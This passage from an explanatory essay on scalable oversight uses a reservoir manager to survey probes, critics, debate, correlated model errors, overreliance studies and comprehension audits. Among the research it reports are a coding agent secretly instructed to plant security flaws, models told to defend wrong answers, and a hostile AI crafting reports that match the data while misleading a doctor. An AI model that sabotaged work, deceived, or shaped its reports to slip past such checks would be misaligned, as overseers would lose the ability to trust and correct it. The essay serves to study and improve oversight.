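| Yes | No | It represents melt but leaves it out of the forecast, by mistake or on purpose |
| No | Yes | It could use melt but does not recognise it in her basin |
| No | No | Melt plays no part in the advice, or the tools missed it |

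If the adviser represents melt and still forecasts 10%, the auditor can train another probe to read whether it expects the inflow to rise. If that probe clearly reads "rise" while the adviser states 10%, that would be strong evidence that the adviser is withholding something. If every test is negative, the manager has some evidence that the adviser's framework doesn't include snow, and she can get it in October, six months before the melt. This evidence is only as reliable as the auditor's first check, because a probe that works on well-studied rivers may fail on hers.

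A positive result can mislead her too. Suppose that, after a winter with hardly any snow, an adviser assumes the slopes above the reservoir are deep in snow and forecasts an 80% chance that the water level will rise. The probe detects a representation of snowmelt, the forecast changes when the auditor alters the activations, and the adviser reports its conclusions accurately. The manager releases water to make room, no meltwater comes, and the town is short of water in June. Preventing this would have required someone to measure the snow on the slopes.

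## Use other AI systems to challenge the adviser's account

Few overseers have access to an adviser's activations, but almost anyone can ask a second AI system to look for faults in its advice. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, which differ in what the human judge has to do. The table applies them to the forecast that the inflow will not rise in a warm dry week.

| Arrangement | What the AI systems do | What the manager has to do |
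|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | The adviser defends "no rise" and answers questions | Think of the right questions |
| Critic | A second system accepts the forecast or objects to it | Check whether the objection is sound |
| Debate | One system defends "no rise", another defends "rise" | Decide which side is right |
| Disagreement resolution | Two systems look for the claim that divides them, and either may change its answer | Check that claim, or the answer they agree on |

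### Question one adviser

Most overseers already use consultancy. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it works in a study of 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They first gave a probability for each option, then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. Next, they spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

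Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%, not a significant difference. Anyone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. On average, participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The lists did little to counter it, perhaps because most of the suggested questions were unhelpful. Experts thought only 39% of them would help a non-expert discover GPT-4's mistakes.

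The manager could easily make the same mistake. If she looks up whether rain raises a river's inflow, she will find plenty of evidence that it does, and all of it will be true of her own basin.

An influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had more encouraging results. People who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations, they found that, on a test of factual knowledge, participants did best when they asked the model nothing. They suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

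A small calculation shows why this would look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions on a two-option test and guesses the rest, scoring 70%. A model scores 75%. If she accepts the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%, even though she has caught none of the model's mistakes on questions she couldn't answer herself. On those questions, their score is just the model's 75%. This explanation does not fit a second test in the 2022 experiment, which asked about long stories. Recchia and colleagues also caution that their own results provide little evidence about more elaborate arrangements.

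### Turn questions into checks with known error rates

In an ordinary conversation, the manager can't measure how much a good answer should reassure her. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows how to measure this using an idea from computer science, the *interactive proof*. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim, and the verifier asks questions that the prover is likely to fail if the claim is false.

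For example, a man claims that he can taste the difference between two brands of cola. A friend tosses a coin to choose one, pours it out of his sight and asks him which it is. Two error rates describe each round:

- The check may pass a false claim. If the man is bluffing, he still guesses right half the time, so this rate is $q = 0.5$.
- The friend may make a mistake, such as mixing up the glasses. Suppose she does so 5% of the time, so she carries out the check correctly with probability $c = 0.95$.

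Zhang and colleagues assume the worst about a botched check, which is that it always passes a false claim. A false claim then passes one round with a probability of at most

$$1 - c(1-q) = 1 - 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.525$$

A true claim passes if neither the man nor the friend makes a mistake. The friend rejects the claim as soon as one check fails.

| Rounds | False claim passes them all (at most) | True claim passes them all (at least) |
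|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 86% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 60% |

If the friend will accept a 5% risk of being fooled, the man must pass five checks. More checks make her less likely to be fooled by a bluff but more likely to reject an honest man. The limit on false acceptance holds no matter how the prover adapts its answers during the questioning, for the same reason that the manager could check her imaginary stake every week when she bet against the adviser.

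The method is impractical when each check is unlikely to find a fault. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks only one of them, a randomly chosen check finds the fault 1% of the time. An organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 passes to bring the risk of accepting the faulty schedule below 5%, but a sound schedule would then have almost no chance of being accepted.

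The guarantee also fails if the list of requirements is incomplete, if the records used for checking are wrong, or if the claim being checked is not the one that matters. Suppose the adviser claims that its release plan keeps the river below flood level in every week of spring. The manager checks random weeks by recalculating the river level from the forecast inflow. The town can still flood even if every check passes, because she has verified only that the river stays low if the forecasts are right. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

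Zhang and colleagues ran conversations between AI models but did not use fixed checks or set a threshold for acceptance. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 91% to 94% of them. On a much harder exam, where Sonnet was not instructed to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones.

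### Add a critic

A critic can raise objections that the judge would not have thought of. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge mark answers as right or wrong. Developers could use such marks to reward a model during training, although this study did not train one. A model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In one of the two conditions compared, a second copy of the model also read the solution and said whether it agreed.

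The critic improved the judge's marking in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The improvements ranged from 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, mostly because the judge caught more wrong solutions.

The pairs that succeeded were those in which the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. One unsuccessful judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its reviewed correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and a program could verify every answer in the study, which is impossible for most advice.

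A single critique gave almost all of the benefit of several rounds of argument, so the manager can save time by asking for one independent objection, as long as she then checks it herself.

### Have two systems debate

In a debate, each AI system defends one answer, even if it would have chosen another. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three short turns each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and about half began with a false belief about the subject.

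Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy sessions, where a single system defended a statement the researchers had assigned to it, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group had started lower, so although its accuracy rose by 16 points, it finished only about 9 points above the consultancy group. Even after a debate, judges chose the false statement about 42% of the time.

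Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. The table shows those without an instruction to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The AI judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had less to learn from the debates. But debate also failed to correct Claude Sonnet 4 when the researchers instructed it to hold a false belief, and its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. A manager who has a small model judge a debate may therefore make worse decisions than if she had read the debate herself.

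She can also ask several colleagues to read the debate. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further. Discussion could do harm among AI judges. In panels made of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The opposite happened in panels of different models.

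### Narrow the disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which two AI systems, unlike debaters, can concede when the other side has a good point. In each turn, the systems look for the *crux*, the premise or step that causes them to disagree, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. If they never agree, the judge still has a narrower question to settle.

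They tested this on 620 expert-level questions that two models had answered differently, one of them correctly. The judges were small AI models.

| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| The disagreement-resolution discussion | 62.1% |

Separate arguments worked better than a debate. Much of the benefit therefore came from having two opinions rather than from the exchange. Always following the stronger model would have given 64.6%, but a judge would need to know which model was stronger.

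The judges contributed very little. The two models ended up agreeing on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the judge almost always accepted it. The experiment also left out every question that both models got wrong from the start. If both of the manager's systems forecast from rain alone, they have no disagreement to resolve.

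### How often different models make the same mistake

This worry is realistic because developers train many models on similar data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. At the average correlation of 0.77, the three models count as only about 1.2 independent ones under the formula for weeks from the same spring.

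Correlations were lower, but still substantial, when small models made rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 between different models across four data sets, and 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model. A different model is therefore a better critic than a second copy, but it is still far from independent.

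The evidence is less clear on whether the manager should also choose a model from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. The study of numerical estimates, however, found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

A majority vote among AI models can miss errors because the models often make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

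Part of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are tempting. Two students who have never met may both write that Sydney is the capital of Australia. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing two models' shared errors with the number expected from how strongly each wrong option attracts other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) makes a similar correction. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku gave the same wrong answer to 10 of the 15 questions they both missed, or 67%, whereas the models' general preferences among the options predicted 31%. The sample is small, and some of the official answers may be wrong.

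The manager should worry about both causes, because "no rain, so no rise" is a tempting answer. A second system that forecasts from rain will agree with the adviser whether or not snow is melting. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 and should not change her mind.

### Give the critic a rival account to defend

Suppose the manager asks a critic to check the adviser's reasoning in a warm dry week. The critic confirms that the rain gauges read zero, that the weather forecast is dry, and that the inflow rose in 10% of such weeks in the tested basins. The adviser's forecast follows from these premises, so the critic may well approve it.

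She then gives a critic another task: "Assume that melting snow feeds this river. Defend that account against the adviser's, and name something I can observe in the next two days that would tell them apart." To do this, the critic has to work out how meltwater behaves, and it concludes that the river's flow should rise and fall each day. Under the adviser's account, there would be no such cycle. The manager normally reads her gauge once a week, but it records the flow every hour, and she finds a clear daily cycle in the hourly record.

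None of the studies above compared these two instructions directly. The nearest evidence is from Elasky and colleagues, who traced most of the errors on their logic puzzles to adopting the proposed solution's "frame". Assigning the critic a rival account should make this less likely. It also reduces the problem of shared errors, because two copies of a model that would give the same forecast can still argue for different ones, as the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 did in the debates.

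The assigned critic will make a good case even when its account is false. It could write just as fluently about meltwater in a basin without snow, and a manager who judged by the quality of the argument might believe it. She should therefore use the critic only to find an observation that would distinguish the accounts, then judge between them by the gauge readings. If she also suspects the farmers' sluices, she can assign a second critic to argue for that account and ask it how the river should behave on days when the gates stay shut.

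This works only if someone suggests melting snow as a cause. If the manager has no alternative to the adviser's account, she can ask several AI systems and the farmer by the river to list everything that can make a river rise in dry weather. She should ask before they read the adviser's reasoning, because people and models that have just read about rain may list few other causes.

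## Decide how far to rely on the advice

In March, the manager has to choose a release plan for the spring. Suppose that, compared with her usual plan, the adviser's plan saves water worth 1 (in millions of dollars, say) if its model suits her basin. If the model doesn't suit it, meltwater pours into a full reservoir and the plan costs her 9. If $p$ is the chance that the model is right, following the plan gains her on average

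$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 9$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 90%. For a gain $G$ and a loss $L$, the threshold is $L/(G+L)$, so she has to be more confident when a mistake would cause a larger loss.

She can lower the threshold by limiting how far she follows the advice. If she follows the plan but never fills the reservoir above 85%, she might gain only 0.6 when the model is right but lose only 2 when it is wrong. The threshold then falls to 2/2.6, or about 77%. The table shows her average gain over her usual plan.

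| Chance that the model is right | Follow the plan in full | Follow it with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −2.00 | −0.18 |
| 85% | −0.50 | +0.21 |
| 97% | +0.70 | +0.52 |

At 70% she should keep her usual plan. The capped plan is best from about 77% to 95%, and she should follow the advice in full only above that range.

### Do not multiply related checks

To estimate $p$, the manager combines the results of her checks. Suppose she starts with even odds and the adviser then passes four checks: it forecasts rainy weeks well, its probabilities are consistent, it gives the same reasons in separate sessions, and a second AI system that also forecasts from rain agrees with it. Suppose also that a right model always passes each check and a wrong one passes half the time. If the checks were independent, a wrong model would pass all four only one time in 16. The odds would then be 16 to 1 in the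 adviser's favour, making $p$ about 94%, and she would follow the capped plan.

But suppose half of the ways the model could be wrong show up in all four checks, and the other half, such as leaving out snow, show up in none. A wrong model then passes all four checks half the time, as often as it would pass one, so the last three add no evidence after the first pass. The odds that the model is right are only 2 to 1, or 67%, so she should keep her usual plan.

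For each new check, she should therefore ask how likely a wrong model is to pass it *given that it passed the earlier ones*. A rain-only adviser would almost certainly pass another test on rainy weeks, but it would pass the earlier test on ten warm dry weeks only about 0.6% of the time. Passing the dry-week test would therefore multiply the odds by more than 150.

The adviser fails that test in her basin, so she should ignore its forecasts for warm dry weeks, however well it did elsewhere. She can keep using it in rainy weeks and cold dry ones.

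### Limit what the adviser can influence

An adviser might also give bad advice on purpose. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much discretion to give a possibly hostile AI whose predictions must match established data.

In one example, a doctor is deciding which patients should have a risky heart treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth -1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The doctor knows from past data what share of patients need the treatment. She can let the AI use one more attribute, such as the timing of a patient's irregular heartbeats, and ask how that attribute relates to needing the treatment. The AI has the correct answer, and its goals are either the same as hers or completely opposed to them. She treats everyone whose reported chance of needing treatment is at least 50%.

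Checking the AI's report against past data doesn't fully protect the doctor. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the attribute separates exactly those patients from the other 60%. A hostile AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the overall rate in the data, and the doctor treats the 60% who don't need treatment.

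She can limit the damage by choosing an attribute that fewer patients have. If just under 20% have it, a hostile AI can get only those patients treated wrongly. To get the other patients treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which is more than 40% of all patients. The last column of the table assumes she weighs the best and worst cases by how likely she thinks each kind of AI is.

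| Share of patients the AI can single out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of a hostile AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Over 1/2 |
| Just under 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.6 | Under 1/3 |

If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the AI has less opportunity to lie. Each extra patient it can single out adds as much to the best-case benefit as to the possible harm, so the doctor should trust it fully if it is more likely to be friendly than hostile, and otherwise not at all. She would trust it partially only if she had a fixed limit on harm, such as mistreating at most 10% of patients.

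The limits on harm also apply to an AI that is merely mistaken, as long as its report matches the data. The most important assumption is that the data are right for the people or places in question. Suppose the manager's only records come from rain-fed basins, where the inflow rises in 10% of dry weeks. An honest adviser that knew about snow would report an 80% chance of a rise in warm dry weeks. In the earlier fifty-week example, 10 of the 35 dry weeks are warm, so the warm weeks alone would bring the rate across all dry weeks to at least about 23%. The manager would reject the honest report because it contradicts her records, and accept the report that considers only rain.

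Fudenberg and Liang also consider only a single decision, so their model doesn't cover an overseer who learns from outcomes.

### Adjust caution after each outcome

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a method that does learn from outcomes, and it doesn't require an estimate of $p$. It works as follows:

1. An AI system proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score $U$. One of them is a safe fallback, such as making room in the reservoir.
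2. Several reviewers, which can be weaker AI models, score every action. An action's penalty $\Delta$ is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's.
3. The method picks the action with the highest $U - \lambda\Delta$, where $\lambda$ is the level of caution.
4. After the outcome, it changes $\lambda$ by $\eta(\text{loss} - \alpha)$. The loss is 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 for a harmless one, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the overseer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps.

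With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.3$, caution rises by 0.27 after a harmful week and falls by 0.03 after a harmless one, so nine harmless weeks undo the effect of one harmful week.

At some level $\bar\lambda$, the method always picks the fallback. If caution starts at $\lambda_0$, the average loss over the first $n$ decisions is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

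This limit applies to any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an opponent, so it still holds when snowmelt arrives. But it can be too loose to help. If $\bar\lambda = 3$ and the manager starts with no caution, the limit is 65% after 20 weeks and falls to about 11% only after 1,000 weeks. If she starts at $\lambda_0 = 3$, it is 15% after 20 weeks. An overseer who makes few decisions should therefore start cautiously and relax as the results come in.

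The guarantee covers only the average. A 10% rate allows five harmful weeks in fifty, and all five could be warm dry weeks. The researchers describe the method as less suitable for very rare catastrophes. The method also assumes that someone observes every loss and that the fallback never causes one, but making room can leave the town short of water in June.

The test of the method used 300 programming tasks. A coding agent proposed three solutions to each task. In half of the tasks, on average, it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in its most thorough solution. A weaker model was called ten times to review each solution.

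| Rule for choosing a solution | Flawed solutions chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets but lost most of the benefit of using the stronger agent. In a separate test, the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. The rate of harm stayed within about 2 percentage points of the target, while a method based on majority votes overshot it substantially. In these tests, the method received immediate feedback on whether each chosen solution was flawed. Overseers often have to wait for that feedback, and a delay slightly weakens the guarantee.

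### How people use advice they cannot check

These rules depend on the overseer holding back when the evidence is weak. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people do. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

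The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. People who follow good advice may not be relying on it too much, because following it is sensible. That explanation doesn't apply when the advice is nearly always wrong.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| Repeat with prerecorded advice | 44% | 3% |
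| Advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with AI got 9.2% right. Some participants must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

The participants had little reason to care about film trivia, and the stakes were only ten cents a question. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not test whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the AI is usually right. But the effect matters to the manager, because she would go to ask the farmer if she thought, "I don't know what this river does in April."

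People can tell good advice from bad to some extent. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports on an experiment in which 359 participants followed correct AI advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions came from the experimenters, not a working product, so the figures don't show how often this happens in hospitals. But the manager faces the same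 sequence, with good forecasts in winter followed by bad ones in spring.

In another simulated study, 223 health professionals were much less accurate when given wrong AI advice than when they had no help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites this result and adds that people defer more when advice is harder to check.

Overseers can also rely on the advice too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it probably missed much of its benefit.

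### What reduces overreliance

Warning people to be sceptical may do little. The German research centre TRR 318 reports an experiment in which such a warning had hardly any effect on how people used an AI's advice. Explanations from the AI can lead to worse decisions. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over having no explanation.

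Paying participants for accuracy helped a little in the film experiments. With reminders of the stakes before every question, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

Another common suggestion is to record one's own answer before reading the advice. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) had 162 people who reported medical training answer questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an AI's analysis and then change their answers if they wished. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, and they changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 2.8% of cases. But when the AI was wrong, they abandoned 10.3% of their right answers.

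This loss is much smaller than the one among the radiologists, but answering first may not be the reason. Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the analysis first, and the two studies differed in their tasks and participants.

Even so, the manager needs only a minute to write down her own forecast, or "I don't know", before reading the advice. She can later use the note to check when the adviser changed her mind and whether she was right to change it. If she looked for evidence only after reading the advice, she would be more prone to confirmation bias.

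### Audit whether people understand what they approve

After months of approving an AI's advice, an overseer may no longer be able to explain her own decisions. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed *comprehension audits* to detect this among staff at AI companies, who increasingly approve AI-produced code and experiments.

Independent auditors choose a piece of work and study it. They question the staff responsible for it at short notice, so nobody has time to cram. The staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. They have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. At least one of them must give an adequate answer for every important aspect.

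The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the staff have fixed the gap. After repeated fails, the whole unit can lose its authority to release products. Individuals face no penalty, which gives them less reason to hide what they don't know.

If 25% of all work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. This calculation requires failures to be independent. An auditor would learn much less from 17 decisions made by one tired manager in the same month than from 17 made by different people.

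Bodkin and colleagues offer indirect evidence that audits are needed. They measured human review in open-source AI projects and found that review comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and mid-2026, whether or not the code showed visible signs of AI use. Fewer comments suggest that reviewers paid less attention, but don't prove that they understood less. Nobody has yet tried the audits in practice.

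They would also need adapting for people who act on advice. A colleague could pick one of last month's releases at random and ask the manager to explain, without consulting the adviser, why she expected no rise, what she had checked and what would have changed her mind. If she can only repeat the adviser's words, she should go back to the capped plan until she can explain the decision herself.

But a manager who also assumes that water comes only from rain would pass easily. She could explain clearly and sincerely that no water would come because no rain had fallen. Someone who knows the river should therefore help write the questions.

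### Check again when something changes

The manager should list in advance the events that require a new check, because after a run of good forecasts she will see little reason for one. The first event on her list is the change of season. A check in January covers only rainy weeks and cold dry ones, so before the first warm dry week she should test the adviser on similar weeks from her archive.

A new user is another reason to check, even if the adviser and the river stay the same. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulated a perfectly rational decision-maker who learns from an accurate prediction model. A single mistaken belief about how the model's training data arose could make the outcomes worse than with no model. In the paper's medical example, a model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. Strong treatment might help if the model learned from patients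 who had little treatment, but it would only add suffering if those patients had the strongest treatment available.

At the reservoir, the adviser might correctly forecast a low river in the town because earlier managers released water every spring to make room in the reservoir. A new manager who concludes from the forecast that these releases are unnecessary could flood the town. Before she starts, a colleague should ask her what pattern of releases she thinks the forecasts are based on.

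Any update to the adviser requires repeating the full set of tests and rechecking any probes the auditor uses, because good results for the old version don't show how the new one behaves. An update can also fix a fault without users noticing. In the TRR 318 experiment, people trusted the AI less as its advice got worse, and their trust didn't fully recover when the advice improved. If an update adds snow to the adviser's framework, the manager may still ignore its forecasts for warm dry weeks. She should keep her ten archived weeks hidden from the developer and run them again after every update.

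## What happens when advice keeps resting on the wrong framework

An adviser's chance errors may partly cancel each other out over time, but the errors caused by a wrong framework all go in the same direction, so they add up.

Suppose the manager makes 50 decisions about the reservoir, each leaving it too full or too empty by a typical 10 units of water. If the errors are independent and average zero, their squares add, and the total is typically about

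$$\sqrt{50 \times 10^2} \approx 71$$

If each decision instead leaves the reservoir too full by 5 units, the errors add up to 50 × 5 = 250 units. The smaller error does more total damage from the fifth decision onwards.

In any one week, a bias of 5 is hard to see among random errors of 10. Over 50 weeks, the random errors average out to within about 1.4 of zero, and the bias becomes obvious. Repetition therefore also makes the fault easier to find, provided that the errors appear in the records and somebody notes the direction of each one. However, following the advice can prevent the errors from being recorded.

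### The least bad version of a wrong framework

An adviser that learns from outcomes can correct its numbers, but only within its framework. The rain-only adviser in the earlier fifty-week example has a *misspecified model*. Even if it learns from local records, it must give the same number for all 35 dry weeks, although 25 are cold and 10 are warm, so no amount of data can make it correct.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how badly a forecast $q$ fits a true chance $p$:

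$$D = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It is zero only when $q = p$. The table gives its average over the 35 dry weeks.

| Forecast for every dry week | Average misfit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.82 |

The best fit is 30%, and more records only make the adviser more confident in it. Economists call such a best-fitting value *pseudo-true*. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, note that a pseudo-true value often differs from the quantity people care about. In the class of problems they study, small changes in the learner's starting beliefs can also keep those beliefs from settling on that value.

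The best fit can depend on what the learner does. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the example of an instructor who praises or criticises a student after each performance. The performances are independent, but the instructor assumes that each would match the last if not for his comment. Suppose he criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest. The ones he criticises average 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, and the next performance is at the mean on average, so criticism seems to add 0.8. Praise seems to subtract 0.8 for the same reason. If he then praises only performances more than one standard deviation above the mean and criticises the rest, praise seems to subtract 1.5. His own behaviour has strengthened his false belief that praise makes performance worse, even though he has tried both kinds of comment many times.

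A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* is a combination of behaviour and belief that meets two conditions:

1. The behaviour is the best choice given the belief.
2. The belief contains only those versions of the framework that best fit the data this behaviour produces.

If $\sigma(x)$ is how often the learner takes action $x$, $Q(x)$ the true distribution of outcomes after it, and $Q_\theta(x)$ the distribution according to version $\theta$ of the framework, the second condition selects the $\theta$ that minimises

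$$\sum_x \sigma(x)\, D\big(Q(x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(x)\big)$$

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles, it settles on such an equilibrium. But it may never settle. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) includes examples in which even the share of time spent on each action keeps changing. Esponda and Pouzo's later survey, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), covers single learners and groups of learners who affect one another.

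### How the advice hides the melt

Suppose now that the manager has no river gauge and works out each week's inflow from the change in the reservoir's level and the water she releases through the gates. This works in winter, while the reservoir is still filling. In warm dry weeks, she follows the advice to keep it full, so meltwater runs over a spillway that has no gauge instead of raising the level. Because the level hasn't changed and she has released nothing extra, she records "no rise".

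The adviser then learns from these records:

| In warm dry weeks, the manager | Rises recorded in 25 cold dry weeks | Rises recorded in 10 warm dry weeks | Chance the adviser learns for dry weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes room | 2.5 | 8 | 30% |
| Keeps the reservoir full | 2.5 | 0 | 7% |

She makes room in the reservoir only if the chance of a rise is above 30%. Keeping the reservoir full leads the adviser to estimate that chance at 7%, which is low enough for her to keep it full, so this is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The spilled water passes the town harmlessly in most springs, but it may do harm after a winter of deep snow.

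Comparing the adviser's framework with the snow-fed one now gives the wrong result. With a working gauge, five warm dry weeks favoured the snow-fed framework by 910 to 1. Here, every warm dry week is recorded as "no rise", which gives odds of 4.5 to 1 against the snow-fed framework. After ten such weeks, the odds against it are 4.5¹⁰, or about 3.4 million to 1, even though it describes the river correctly.

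A rival that accounted for both the snow and the missing spill would do better. It would predict no recorded rises while the reservoir is full, and 10% in cold dry weeks. But the adviser's 7% is close to both figures, so the evidence would favor the rival by only about 2.4 to 1 a year and would take four years to pass 20 to 1.

### Which wrong frameworks survive a better rival

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), later published in the *American Economic Review*, examines when a decision-maker who compares her framework with a rival will keep a wrong one for good. She uses one framework at a time and tracks the likelihood ratio between the two. She switches to the rival when the ratio in its favour exceeds a fixed threshold, and switches back only if the ratio falls below one divided by that threshold. For scale, statisticians often treat a likelihood ratio of 20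 to 1 as strong evidence.

In Ba's main example, an artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, which costs him 0, 1.5 or 5. His sales are (effort + talent) × demand, plus random noise. His talent is 1 and demand is 2, so an effort of 1 is best. He has a wrong belief about his talent, which he never questions within his framework, and he estimates demand from his sales.

| Talent he believes he has | Effort | Average sales | Demand he infers | Next effort |
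|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (overconfident) | 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (underconfident) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

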